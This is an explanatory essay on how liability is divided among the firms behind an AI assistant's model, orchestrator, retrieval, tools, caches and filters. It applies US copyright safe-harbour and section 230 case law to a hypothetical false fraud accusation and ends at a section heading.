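# Where an AI system ends for legal accountability when retrieval, tools, caches and filters shape its output

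## The parts of an AI system and the legal question they raise

An AI system is the whole chatbot or online assistant that a person uses. At its centre is a model, a trained network that turns input text into output text. More ordinary software around the model searches for documents, queries databases, stores old answers for reuse and blocks unwanted text. Different companies often supply these parts. If an answer is false, copies someone's article or leads to a bad purchase, a court may have to decide which of the companies is legally responsible.

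In deciding who is legally responsible for information, courts and legislatures already distinguished those who only carry it from those who contribute to it. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, but a telephone company is not responsible for a slander that a caller speaks over its lines. This distinction is hard to apply to an AI answer because carrying and contributing happen within the same few seconds, in software from several firms.

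AI systems normally combine parts from different suppliers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At the end of 2025, nearly all of them depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, combines OpenAI's models with a separate protection layer, PurpleLlama, and the business customer then configures the result. The Index describes the finished agent as "a joint product of the platform and the business user" and notes that neither side can fully see what the other contributed. ChatGPT Agent is one exception, because OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software, though not the websites and outside tools that the agent uses.

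### One question on its way through the system

Suppose a retailer runs a purchasing assistant on its website. A customer who is about to order a machine asks whether the supplier is reliable, and the assistant replies that a court convicted the supplier of fraud. The retailer is the deployer, the company that uses the AI system in its own business, but it built almost none of the system. One firm supplies the model and another supplies the orchestrator, the software that controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. Three other firms supply the web search service, the tool that looks up entries in the company register, and the filter that checks answers, so six companies, including the retailer, contributed to the reply.

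The customer's question reaches the orchestrator first. *LIFE* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, has this component split a request into subtasks, select tools, keep a log and manage the context window, which is the limited space for text in the model's input. In the example, the orchestrator adds the retailer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools, so the customer's own words may be a small part of what the model receives. The orchestrator stores the conversation and usually a log of each step. The retailer may run this software on its own machines, in which case the orchestrator firm sold a program and may never see an answer. If the firm runs the software as a service instead, it takes part in every answer.

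The next part is retrieval, which fetches documents when a user asks a question so that their text can go into the model's input. OpenAI's developer documentation for its web search tool shows that the model, the developer and the search service all affect this step. The model's output normally determines whether a search happens. The developer can limit the search to up to 100 named domains, or exclude up to 100, and can set roughly how much text from the results reaches the model. The search service picks the pages and reduces them to extracts. It also returns a list of the citations that appear in the answer and an often longer list of every address consulted. A customer who follows the links under an answer may therefore never find the page that a false claim came from.

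The model then composes new text from everything in its input and the patterns that training left in its weights, the numbers that make up the network. This step changes the material more than any other. For example, the model can combine a passage from one page with a date from another into a sentence that neither page contains. The weights stay the same while the model answers, so the model stores nothing, although the company running it may keep records. That company is usually the model's developer, but if the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

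A model's output may be a tool call instead of a finished answer. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies details, such as a company name. Software outside the model carries out the request and puts the result into the model's next input. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own". With most tools, the developer's own application runs the operation, and the model receives only a description of the tool and the result. With a few, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers. The same company can therefore supply only the model for one call and also operate the tool for the next.

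In the example, the register tool selects the record that best matches the supplier's name, and the firm that runs the tool may log the query. The model then summarises the record in prose. If the record shows a charge that prosecutors later dropped, but the summary reports a conviction, the tool returned accurate data and the model introduced the error. If the tool returned the record of another company with a similar name, the error arose in the tool's selection, and the model may have summarised that record accurately.

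The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now a common way of connecting to tools that other firms run. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined support it. In July 2026 the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Under the protocol, the application that the user meets is the "host" (unrelated to the legal sense of "host" discussed below). The host runs a separate "client" for each "server", and each server offers a tool or source of data. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs. The register firm in the example would see a request to look up a company, but not why the customer asked, what the search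 service found or what the assistant told the customer. The protocol governs only this exchange, and whoever builds the application decides what it does with the material afterwards.

An agent can repeat the sequence of search, tool call and further writing many times. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts this with a simple request to draft an email, where the model produces one text and the user decides whether to send it. In an agent, early results steer later steps before anyone sees them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, points out that one biased search result can shape later tool calls in ways that are hard to attribute to any single component.

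If a cache holds an answer to an earlier question that looks similar enough to the new one, the orchestrator can return that answer without calling the model.

The answer passes through a filter before it goes out, which is software that blocks, removes or rewrites text using a rule or a classifier. Filters can also run earlier in the process. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends placing such checks close to where tools connect and before any step that affects the outside world. The filter's operator may keep a copy of whatever it flagged. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents generally offer these protections as optional modules and leave the business customer to set them up. In the example, the filter firm wrote the classifier, but the retailer may have chosen the categories it detects. A filter designed to catch insults and threats will let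 through a calmly worded false report of a conviction.

What the customer finally reads appears on the retailer's page, under the retailer's name.

### Three kinds of cache

Engineers use the word "cache" for several things that have very different effects on an answer.

A prompt cache stores computation so that the model doesn't have to repeat it. A model must process its whole input before it can write, and much of that input, such as standing instructions and tool descriptions, is the same from one request to the next. OpenAI saves the intermediate numerical states from this processing, not the text itself, and reuses them when a later request begins in exactly the same way. The model still generates a fresh response each time. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, its cache also requires a complete match, and the response is identical to the one an uncached request would have produced.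 Anthropic keeps entries for at least five minutes, or an hour for a higher price, and never shares them between customer organisations. A prompt cache makes an answer cheaper and faster but doesn't affect whether the assistant calls the supplier a fraudster.

A semantic cache stores finished answers and reuses them for new questions. *ContextCache* (2025) sets out the usual mechanism. Software turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that questions with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares the new vector *a* with a stored vector *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

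similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

If the value exceeds a preset threshold, the system treats the two questions as equivalent and returns the stored answer. A lower threshold saves more calls to the model but produces more of what *MemBoost* (2026) describes as false hits, where the user receives the answer to a different question that merely looks similar. *SemanticALLI* (2026) points out that similarity captures the general idea of a request but can miss the constraints that make an answer correct. For example, asking whether a supplier has a fraud conviction produces nearly the same vector for two suppliers whose names differ by a word, even though the correct answers may differ.

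*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caching on 10,000 synthetic shopping requests. Every hit from GPTCache, an established semantic cache, was wrong. The paper's own method reused stored work for over 97% of requests that differed only in details such as the item, with about 2% wrong hits, but it did worse when the phrasing also varied. The requests were similar in form but needed different answers, which is close to the worst case for a semantic cache, so the GPTCache result does not indicate error rates in general. It does suggest that semantic caches can be unreliable when the right answer depends on a name.

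A stored search index holds copies of other people's pages, collected in advance and arranged for quick lookup. OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to indexed and cached material instead of the live web. It warns in its help pages that this material can be inaccurate, incomplete or outdated, or contain malicious instructions. If a newspaper corrects a report about the supplier on Monday, an index built on Sunday still contains the old version. The index limits what the model can read, and the firm that maintains it decides how often to refresh it.

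### Conduits, caches, hosts and publishers

The legal categories predate these systems. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created safe harbours, rules that exempt an intermediary from liability while it meets certain conditions. They cover transmitting material, caching it temporarily, storing it for users and providing search tools. The European Union adopted a similar scheme for conduits, caches and hosts in 2000 and carried it over into the Digital Services Act of 2022. A conduit transmits other people's information without choosing or changing it. A cache, in this legal sense, keeps a temporary copy to deliver the same information more efficiently to later recipients. A host stores what its users supply. A publisher, who selects or adopts a statement, falls outside these protections and is liable for it much as its writer is.

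All of these categories assume that somebody wrote a message and that a service then did one thing to it. In the purchasing example, nobody outside the system wrote the sentence that the customer read. The search firm stored and selected material, the orchestrator arranged it, and the model composed the sentence. The semantic cache fits the categories especially badly. It returns its text unaltered, as a legal cache should, but the exemption in EU law concerns passing information on to people who requested it. If a customer asks about one supplier and the cache returns a stored answer about another, the wording is unchanged but the answer is now false. Matching by similarity therefore breaks the legal assumption that a cache gives people the information they requested. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about the technical assumptions of classic caching.

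Some of the parts still resemble the old categories when taken individually. The network that carries the data is a conduit by any definition, and a register tool that returns official records word for word is close to one. The combination is harder to classify. Jenkins and colleagues find that existing duties attach to roles that map poorly onto a chain of such parts, though they do not find that rules are missing. They add that proof is a problem, because the person supervising an agent may see only the final output when the decisive event happened in an earlier tool call, and the log of that call may belong to another company.

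One approach could be to hold responsible the party that was able to refuse. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, uses Promise Theory, a theory of cooperation between independent agents, to argue that responsibility lies downstream. The operator of the model is responsible for accepting a prompt and replying to it. The firm that builds the agent is responsible for acting on the reply, and even for rejecting false results from its tools. This approach follows where decisions are made, since an orchestrator can discard what it receives. But software that can reject a result may still be unable to tell that it is false, and a well-formed register entry for the wrong company contains little that would reveal the error. Burgess also places final responsibility for using the whole chain on the end user, which fits poorly when the injured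 party is the supplier, who never used the assistant.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the opposing argument that, because no single entity controls the whole chain, placing the whole burden on one makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, but they fit the model to the setting where harm occurs. Both arguments concern where responsibility ought to lie, whereas a court has to begin with narrower questions.

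### Authorship, exemption and liability

"Accountability" can mean being the author of a statement or act, losing an exemption, or ultimately being liable. Much confusion about AI cases comes from treating these three meanings as the same.

The question of authorship is whose statement it is. The supplier might say that the retailer made the accusation, since it appeared on the retailer's page, or that the firm behind the model did, since the model composed the words. More than one firm may count as an author. The answer may differ when the question is whose act something was, such as placing an order.

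If the search firm counts as a host for the pages in its index, an exemption may protect it from claims over those pages, whatever they contain, as long as it meets the conditions. These exemptions protect those who deal in other people's information, so whether a firm can use one often depends on whether it authored the statement. A firm can also lose the exemption without having written anything, for example by ignoring a proper notice that a page is unlawful.

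Liability is the outcome of the legal claim. To win a claim over the accusation of fraud, the supplier would have to prove defamation under the applicable law, which commonly requires a damaging statement communicated to someone else and, in many places, some degree of fault. The defendant can then raise defences.

Losing an exemption does not itself create liability. According to the recitals to the Digital Services Act, its rules establish only when an intermediary cannot be held liable and give no basis for holding it liable. Similarly, under the American copyright statute, a service that misses the safe harbour can still rely on every other defence. Suppose the search firm ignores the supplier's notice and loses its protection, and it then turns out that a court did convict the supplier. In most legal systems the supplier's claim fails because the statement was true. An exemption does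 not end every dispute either, since a European court can still order an exempt intermediary to stop or prevent an infringement.

The distinction also affects how much a judgment establishes. When an American judge refuses to dismiss a case on immunity grounds, the claimant may proceed but must still prove the claim. A ruling that an AI answer is a company's own statement goes further, but it leaves open whether the statement was false, whether the company was at fault and whether another firm in the chain must share liability.

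## Automatic copying and caching in United States copyright law

Computers cannot pass on or store a text without copying it, so American copyright law needed rules early on for who is responsible for copies that machines make automatically. Suppose the purchasing assistant's answer repeats three paragraphs from a newspaper's investigation of the supplier. By the time the customer reads them, copies may exist in a search index, the orchestrator's memory, the model's input and a cache, on machines belonging to different companies. A direct infringer, meaning whoever does the copying, is liable even without knowing that the text was protected. Liability therefore depends largely on which company, if any, counts as having made each copy.

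### Netcom and the automatic relay

Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister and critic of the church, posted parts of L. Ron Hubbard's works to a newsgroup on Usenet, a worldwide network of servers that passed messages to one another. Erlich connected through a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users. The board reached the Internet through Netcom, a large access provider. Netcom's software automatically copied each message, kept it for eleven days and made it available to other servers. The copyright holders asked Netcom to shut Erlich out. Netcom refused, arguing that it could not screen postings in advance and that shutting him out would require cutting off all of Klemesrud's users.

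District Judge Whyte (1995), in *Religious Tech. Center v. Netcom On-Line Comm.*, accepted that Netcom's computers held copies in the legal sense, but ruled that Netcom had not directly infringed the right to make them. Direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", and Netcom had only installed a system that treated every message alike. Whyte compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. Under the copyright holders' theory, every Usenet server in the world would have infringed. The word "volition" is slightly misleading, because Netcom intended its system to copy messages but did nothing to single out Hubbard's works.

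The copyright holders' warning letter mattered for contributory infringement, which is liability for helping someone else infringe, but not for direct infringement, where knowledge is irrelevant. Under the test Whyte applied, a company was liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Netcom had left the messages up without looking at them, so Whyte let that claim proceed. Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to control the infringer and a direct financial benefit from the infringement. Netcom had suspended accounts over a thousand times, which suggested control, but the vicarious claim failed because Netcom charged a fixed fee and earned nothing extra from Erlich's postings.

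### The safe harbours in section 512

According to the online treatise Digital Law Online, Congress later codified the approach of Netcom and similar rulings in section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 512 protects a qualifying service from paying damages or costs for copyright infringement and limits the orders a court can make against the service. It does not apply to defamation claims.

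Section 512(a) covers conduits, including the short-lived copies that transmission involves. It has five conditions:

1. Someone other than the service starts or directs the transmission.
2. The process is automatic, and the service does not select the material.
3. The service does not select the recipients, except by responding automatically to another person's request.
4. The service keeps no copy that outsiders can ordinarily reach, and keeps none available to the intended recipients for longer than the transmission reasonably needs.
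5. The service does not modify the content.

The definition of "service provider" in section 512(k) makes the conduit rule stricter by requiring a conduit to carry material "of the user's choosing" between points that the user specifies. For the other safe harbours, the definition covers any provider of online services or network access, which would include most of the companies behind the assistant.

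Section 512(b) covers caching, but only in a particular sequence of events. Someone else, such as a newspaper, puts material online. A user requests it and receives it through the service's network. The service then automatically stores a temporary copy for later users who request the same material from the newspaper. Five further conditions apply:

1. Later users receive the material with its content unmodified.
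2. The service follows the newspaper's rules on refreshing or updating the copy, if those rules use an accepted industry standard and do not unreasonably impair caching.
3. The service does not interfere with technology that tells the newspaper what it would have learned from direct visits, such as visitor numbers, as long as that technology does not significantly disrupt the cache.
4. If the newspaper requires payment or a password, the service gives access only to users who have met that requirement.
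5. If the newspaper published the material without the copyright owner's permission, the service removes its copy promptly after a proper notice. This duty applies only once the original has gone offline or a court has ordered its removal.

Search tools have their own rule in section 512(d), which protects a service against claims for "referring or linking users" to infringing material. To qualify, the service must remove the link promptly once it learns of the infringement or receives a proper notice. It also must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. The rule covers only the link, so text that the service copies from the linked page raises a separate claim.

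To qualify for any of these protections, a company must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and it must accommodate standard technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Courts must judge each function separately, so a company can be protected for its links but not for its cache.

### Who makes the copy

A service outside the safe harbours can still argue that it made no copy, or that someone else made it. Cablevision, a cable television company, made both arguments. In 2006 it announced a video recorder that would be housed in its own building instead of the customer's home. The customer would press "record" on an ordinary remote control, and Cablevision's server would save the programme on disk space allocated to that customer. Film studios and television networks sued before the launch. They alleged only direct infringement, and Cablevision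 gave up any defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. The decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008) therefore depended heavily on what counted as a copy and who had made it.

To offer recording, Cablevision had to run all its programming through temporary stores called buffers. One held at most 0.1 seconds of each channel while the server checked whether any customer wanted the programme, and another held at most 1.2 seconds. The buffering happened whether or not anyone had requested a recording, and nobody disputed that Cablevision itself did it.

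The court still found no infringement in the buffers. A copy exists under the Copyright Act only if the work is "fixed", which the court read to mean that the medium must hold the work in a form that someone can perceive or reproduce, and must do so for "more than transitory duration". The buffers met the first requirement but not the second, because new data replaced the old within 1.2 seconds. The trial court had relied on *MAI v. Peak*, a 1993 ruling that a repair company copied software by loading it into a computer's working memory. The Second Circuit said that the software had probably stayed in memory for several minutes, and that the earlier court had not considered duration. A commentary on Eric Goldman's law blog, *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, says the judges had to work against a lot of precedent to reach this result. The court set no dividing line between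 1.2 seconds and several minutes, and described the inquiry as specific to the facts.

The recordings on the hard disks lasted, so the court had to decide who made them. It looked for the "volitional conduct that causes the copy to be made" and attributed it to the customer who ordered a particular programme, not to Cablevision, which built and ran the system. When a customer asks a copy shop employee for a copy, the employee makes it, but a customer who uses the shop's photocopier makes the copy. Cablevision's system carried out commands automatically, as a photocopier does. Cablevision chose which channels to offer but had no control over the programmes on them. The court contrasted this with video on demand, where the company selects the individual titles in advance.

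The Second Circuit supported this narrow view of direct infringement by reasoning that contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection" for copyright owners. That argument is weaker now because the Supreme Court restricted contributory liability in 2026.

### Cached pages and Aereo's antennas

A federal court in Nevada had already applied the volition requirement to stored web pages in *Blake A. Field v. Google, Inc.* (2006). Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine, kept a copy of each page, and a "Cached" link in the search results let users open it. Blake Field, a lawyer and author, created 51 works in three days, published them on a website, invited search engines to crawl it, and sued Google for $2.55 million. He knew that a short tag in each page's code would have prevented the cached links.

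Google won on every ground. The court held that the user who clicked the link created the copy, and that Google's computers merely responded to the click. It also found that, even if Google had made the copy, Field's silence gave Google an implied licence and barred the claim, and the use was fair.

The court also applied section 512(b). Google kept pages for about 14 to 20 days, which the court accepted as temporary because an earlier ruling had treated AOL's 14-day storage of Usenet messages as transient. It counted Google as the person who first requested the page, because Google's crawler made the request. It also accepted that one of the cache's main purposes was to serve users who could not reach the original site.

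This is a generous reading of the caching rule, and it comes from a trial court whose decisions do not bind other courts. Field had deliberately set up the claim and challenged only the copy that a user obtained by clicking, so the court did not rule on the crawler's original copy. A user who clicked the link also chose a specific page and received the whole page, with a notice that it was a snapshot.

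After these rulings, a company might hope to avoid liability by designing its technology so that the customer always starts the copying or transmission. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the Internet for a monthly fee, had such a system, with thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned that person an antenna, saved a personal copy and streamed it a few seconds behind the broadcast. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment and that its subscribers performed the programmes, privately and to themselves.

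Breyer (2014), writing for six justices of the Supreme Court in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.*, rejected the argument. He reasoned that Congress had amended the Copyright Act in 1976 to cover cable systems, and that Aereo was overwhelmingly like one. Unlike a cable system's, Aereo's equipment stayed idle until a subscriber clicked, but he thought neither subscribers nor broadcasters would notice that difference. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Scalia argued in dissent that volitional conduct was the right bright-line test and that Aereo played no part in selecting content.

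Breyer wrote for the majority that a user's selection of content "may well bear on" cases about other kinds of service, and SCOTUSblog reported that the Court repeatedly confined its ruling to broadcast television. Aereo also concerned the right to perform a work publicly, whereas a written AI answer mainly involves the right to copy. The case therefore doesn't decide who copies the newspaper's paragraphs, but it does show that a user's click won't always protect a company whose business is delivering other people's works.

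### What Cox leaves of liability for supplying a service

Even if the user makes the copy, the company supplying the service may be liable for the user's infringement. The Supreme Court sharply narrowed this liability in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides Internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices that linked subscribers' connections to illegal file sharing. Sony pointed out that Cox closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded $1 billion.

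All nine justices ruled for Cox on contributory liability, and Justice Thomas wrote the opinion for a majority of seven. Under that opinion, a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Tyler Ochoa, a law professor, concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seemingly rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, under which Netcom had faced a possible trial.

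Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule because earlier decisions had left room for other forms of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also argued that the ruling makes the safe harbour obsolete for access providers, because they no longer risk liability if they keep serving known infringers. The majority answered that the 1998 statute created defences and did not make anyone liable.

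A firm that rents out a general-purpose orchestrator is therefore unlikely to be contributorily liable merely because it knows that some customers use the tool to copy articles. A firm that advertises its tool as a way around newspaper paywalls could still be liable for inducement. Firms can also still be vicariously liable, because the Supreme Court did not review that doctrine. This risk could be greater for AI companies than for Cox, because they can often restrict sources and block outputs, whereas Cox could not directly control what its subscribers did online. The copyright owner would still have to prove a direct financial benefit.

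Cox concerns only liability for someone else's infringement. If the AI company itself makes the copy, its lack of intent is no defence, so copyright owners now have more reason to argue that the company is the direct infringer.

### Applying the rules to a gateway, two caches and an index

A model gateway passes requests from an application to a model and returns the replies. The table applies the statutory conditions to a gateway that only relays traffic, to the two kinds of AI cache described earlier, and to a stored search index. "Open" means the rulings above do not settle the point, and a dash means the condition has nothing to apply to.

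| Condition in section 512 | Relay-only gateway | Prompt cache | Semantic cache | Retrieval index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) Someone else starts the transmission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not when collecting pages |
| (a)(2) Automatic, without selecting material | Yes | Yes | Open: software picks the answer | Open: software picks the pages |
| (a)(3) Does not select recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
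| (a)(4) No accessible or lasting copies | Yes, without readable logs | Open | No | No |
| (a)(5) No modification | Yes | No | Stored answer only | Whole pages only |
| (k) User chooses the material and the end points | Open | No | No | No |
| (b)(1)(A) Someone else put the material online | – | Retrieved pages only | Open | Yes |
| (b)(1)(B) A first user requested and received it | – | Open | Open | Yes, if courts follow *Field* |
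| (b)(1)(C) Temporary storage for later users who request it from the source | – | No | No, unless the request is the same | Open |
| (b)(2)(A) Later users receive it unmodified | – | – | Stored answer only | Whole pages only |
| (b)(2)(B) Follows refresh rules | – | – | Only if built in | Only if built in |
| (b)(2)(C) Does not block usage data | – | – | Open | Only if built in |
| (b)(2)(D) Respects paywalls and passwords | – | – | Only if built in | Only if built in |
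| (b)(2)(E) Removes material after notice | – | Usually, by expiry | Only if it records sources | Yes, if it acts on notices |
| (d) Protection for links | – | – | Links only | Links only |

The gateway has the strongest position. Under Whyte's reasoning it would probably not be a direct infringer even without the safe harbour. But common extra features can take it outside the conduit rule. If it sends each request to whichever model is cheapest, the user no longer specifies the end point. If it inserts instructions or deletes names, it modifies the content. If it keeps old answers readable for months, it stores them longer than transmission requires. It is also unclear whether an AI answer is "material of the user's choosing". The retailer's customer asked a question without asking for the newspaper's paragraphs, whereas someone who types a web address chooses the page.

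A prompt cache does not qualify for the caching rule because it does not deliver stored material to anyone. Its operator would have to argue instead that the numerical states it saves are not a copy of the article. The storage time makes that difficult, since five minutes is far longer than the 1.2 seconds in *Cablevision* and close to the several minutes that the Second Circuit assumed the data in *MAI* was stored. The better argument is that nobody can read the article in the stored numbers. But the statutory definition of a copy covers works that people can perceive with the help of a machine, so this argument fails if software can reconstruct the text.

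A semantic cache, which reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an earlier one, usually falls outside the safe harbor in section 512(b), because the second user has not requested the same material from its source. The stored answer is also no longer linked to that source. If it includes three paragraphs from a newspaper article, they stay in the cache after the newspaper withdraws the article. If the article was behind a paywall, the cache may show them to people who never paid. The operator could address both problems by recording the sources and access conditions of every stored answer, but the cache would still usually fall outside section 512(b) because the two requests differ.

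Without the safe harbour, the operator would argue that its software responded automatically to the customer, as Cablevision's did. The copyright owner could reply that Cablevision's customers ordered a specific programme and users clicked on specific pages to open Field's cached works, while the retailer's customer never selected the stored text. The operator set the similarity threshold and its software chose the answer, whereas Netcom's system copied everything indiscriminately. None of these rulings decides whether a choice by software counts as the conduct of the company that runs it.

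For a retrieval index, the two copying steps should be analyzed separately. When the assistant asks for information about the supplier, the search firm sends extracts to the model. *Field* only partly supports the firm, because Google delivered a whole page to a person who had asked for it. For the firm to rely on the case, a court would have to accept that supplying a model with extracts makes the original page available to users. Keeping pages in the index for many months would also far exceed the 14 to 20 days that the Nevada court called temporary.

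The search firm's position is weaker for the copy it made when it collected the page, because no user had asked for anything yet. Cablevision's buffers also copied data before any user asked for it, and the Second Circuit treated that buffering as Cablevision's own act. Cablevision avoided liability for this because the data disappeared within 1.2 seconds. An index keeps the page for later use, so the search firm would need permission or a fair use defence. Publishers are now contesting that defence in suits over answers built from retrieved articles.

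## Section 230 and Meta's AI advertising tool

The newspaper whose paragraphs the assistant repeated can bring a copyright claim. The supplier's complaint is that the accusation of fraud is false and damaging. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, largely determines which companies the supplier can sue. Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so it is no defence to copying an article. Its protection against defamation and most other civil claims over online content is stronger than that of the copyright safe harbours, because a service keeps it even if it ignores a complaint.

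### Information that someone else provided

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two companies can therefore both be content providers for the same sentence, in which case neither can claim immunity for it.

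A defendant must meet three requirements. It has to provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim has to treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information has to come from someone else. Many companies behind an AI system could meet the first requirement. The definition includes suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or can cache, search or translate it, if they give multiple users access to a server. The dispute over AI mostly concerns the third requirement. (Section 230(c)(2) separately protects the good-faith blocking of objectionable material.)

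The leading early case on section 230 is *Zeran v. America Online*. Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an unknown person posted hoax advertisements on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts but received many abusive calls. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared, and he sued AOL for reacting too slowly. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled for AOL in 1997. It held that section 230 bars claims over an editor's ordinary work, such as deciding whether to "publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content", and that AOL kept this immunity even though Zeran had warned it about the advertisements.

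The word "alter" covers both correcting a text's spelling and reversing its meaning. The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) offered a way to separate the two. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing and required them to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit* reported the majority's objection that the site demanded information the law would bar a person from asking for face to face or by telephone. The court held that a site counts as a developer of unlawful content, and loses its immunity, when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) contrasted this with providing "neutral" tools for communication. Roommates.com lost immunity for the required questions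 but kept it for a comment box where users wrote what they liked.

Chief Judge Kozinski gave an example that resembles a bad AI summary. An editor who shortens a user's message keeps the immunity, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork". The case also shows that a company can lose immunity and still win. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Roommates.com because federal housing law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate within a shared home.

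In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a company that sold personal data online, including telephone records. Accusearch passed customers' orders to outside researchers and delivered what they found. It argued that the researchers had provided the information. The court held that a service is responsible for developing content if it specifically encourages what makes that content offensive, and Accusearch had paid researchers to obtain records that the law kept confidential.

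This arrangement is similar to one in which an orchestrator sends a tool call and delivers the result. The firm running the orchestrator would not lose its immunity by requesting a public register entry, since the request encourages nothing unlawful, but it might lose it by building a product to find people's private telephone records.

### A search preview, a map pin and a criminal record

Three later appeals concerned services that changed the form of other people's information. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (Sutton, 2016), the Sixth Circuit considered a Google search preview. Colin O'Kroley had searched for his own name and found it next to the words "indecency with a child", with an ellipsis between them. He had never been involved in such a case. A service that summarised Texas judgments had listed his unrelated lawsuit directly after one about child indecency. O'Kroley sued for $19.2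 trillion and lost. Google's software had removed spaces and altered the font, which Judge Sutton regarded as ordinary editing, and the misleading ellipsis was already in the source. The court did not decide whether the result would have been different if Google's software had joined the two entries itself.

Garland's 2019 opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* went further. Fourteen locksmith companies complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo showed fraudulent competitors on their maps. Some of these competitors gave only a Washington area code and a general service area. The search engines allegedly placed a pin at an arbitrary point within that area, which Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called "faux precision" in his blog post *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion* (2019). Garland still granted immunity,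 reasoning that the fraudsters' information limited where the pin could go and that a "neutral algorithm" treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

Garland limited the ruling by declining to hold that section 230 protects everything derived from other people's information, and by rejecting the search engines' suggestion that they would be immune even if they invented addresses. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Issues Strong CDA 230 Ruling* (2019) agreed with the result but criticised the word "neutral", which most people and earlier rulings use differently. The label is a poor guide for AI systems because a model can apply the same process to every source and still make up a criminal conviction.

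Public Data lost in *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (Richardson, 2022). The service bought official records, rewrote them in its own format and sold access to employers and others. Robert McBride alleged that its report made him look guilty of every offence listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges. According to the complaint, Public Data had removed the outcomes of the charges and substituted its own brief summaries. McBride did not get the job he had applied for.

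Richardson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, adopted the material contribution test. A service must have gone beyond traditional editing and "materially contributed to what made the content unlawful"; contributing to some other part of the text is not enough. According to McBride, the records were accurate when Public Data received them, and its changes made them misleading. Richardson compared such changes to cutting letters out of a magazine to make a ransom note, since a person who does that is hardly acting as the magazine's editor.

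The source of the falsehood explains the different results better than the amount of processing does. O'Kroley's misleading ellipsis came from the case summary service, and the fraudulent locksmiths supplied the false impression that they were local, whereas Public Data allegedly created the inaccuracy itself. Richardson did not ask whether an employee or a computer had written the summaries. Goldman complained in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* (2022) that the decision seemed to overwrite core parts of *Zeran*, which had listed altering content as a protected function. Richardson read *Zeran* to mean editorial alterations, not changes of substance that introduce the falsehood.

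### The scam advertisements in Bouck

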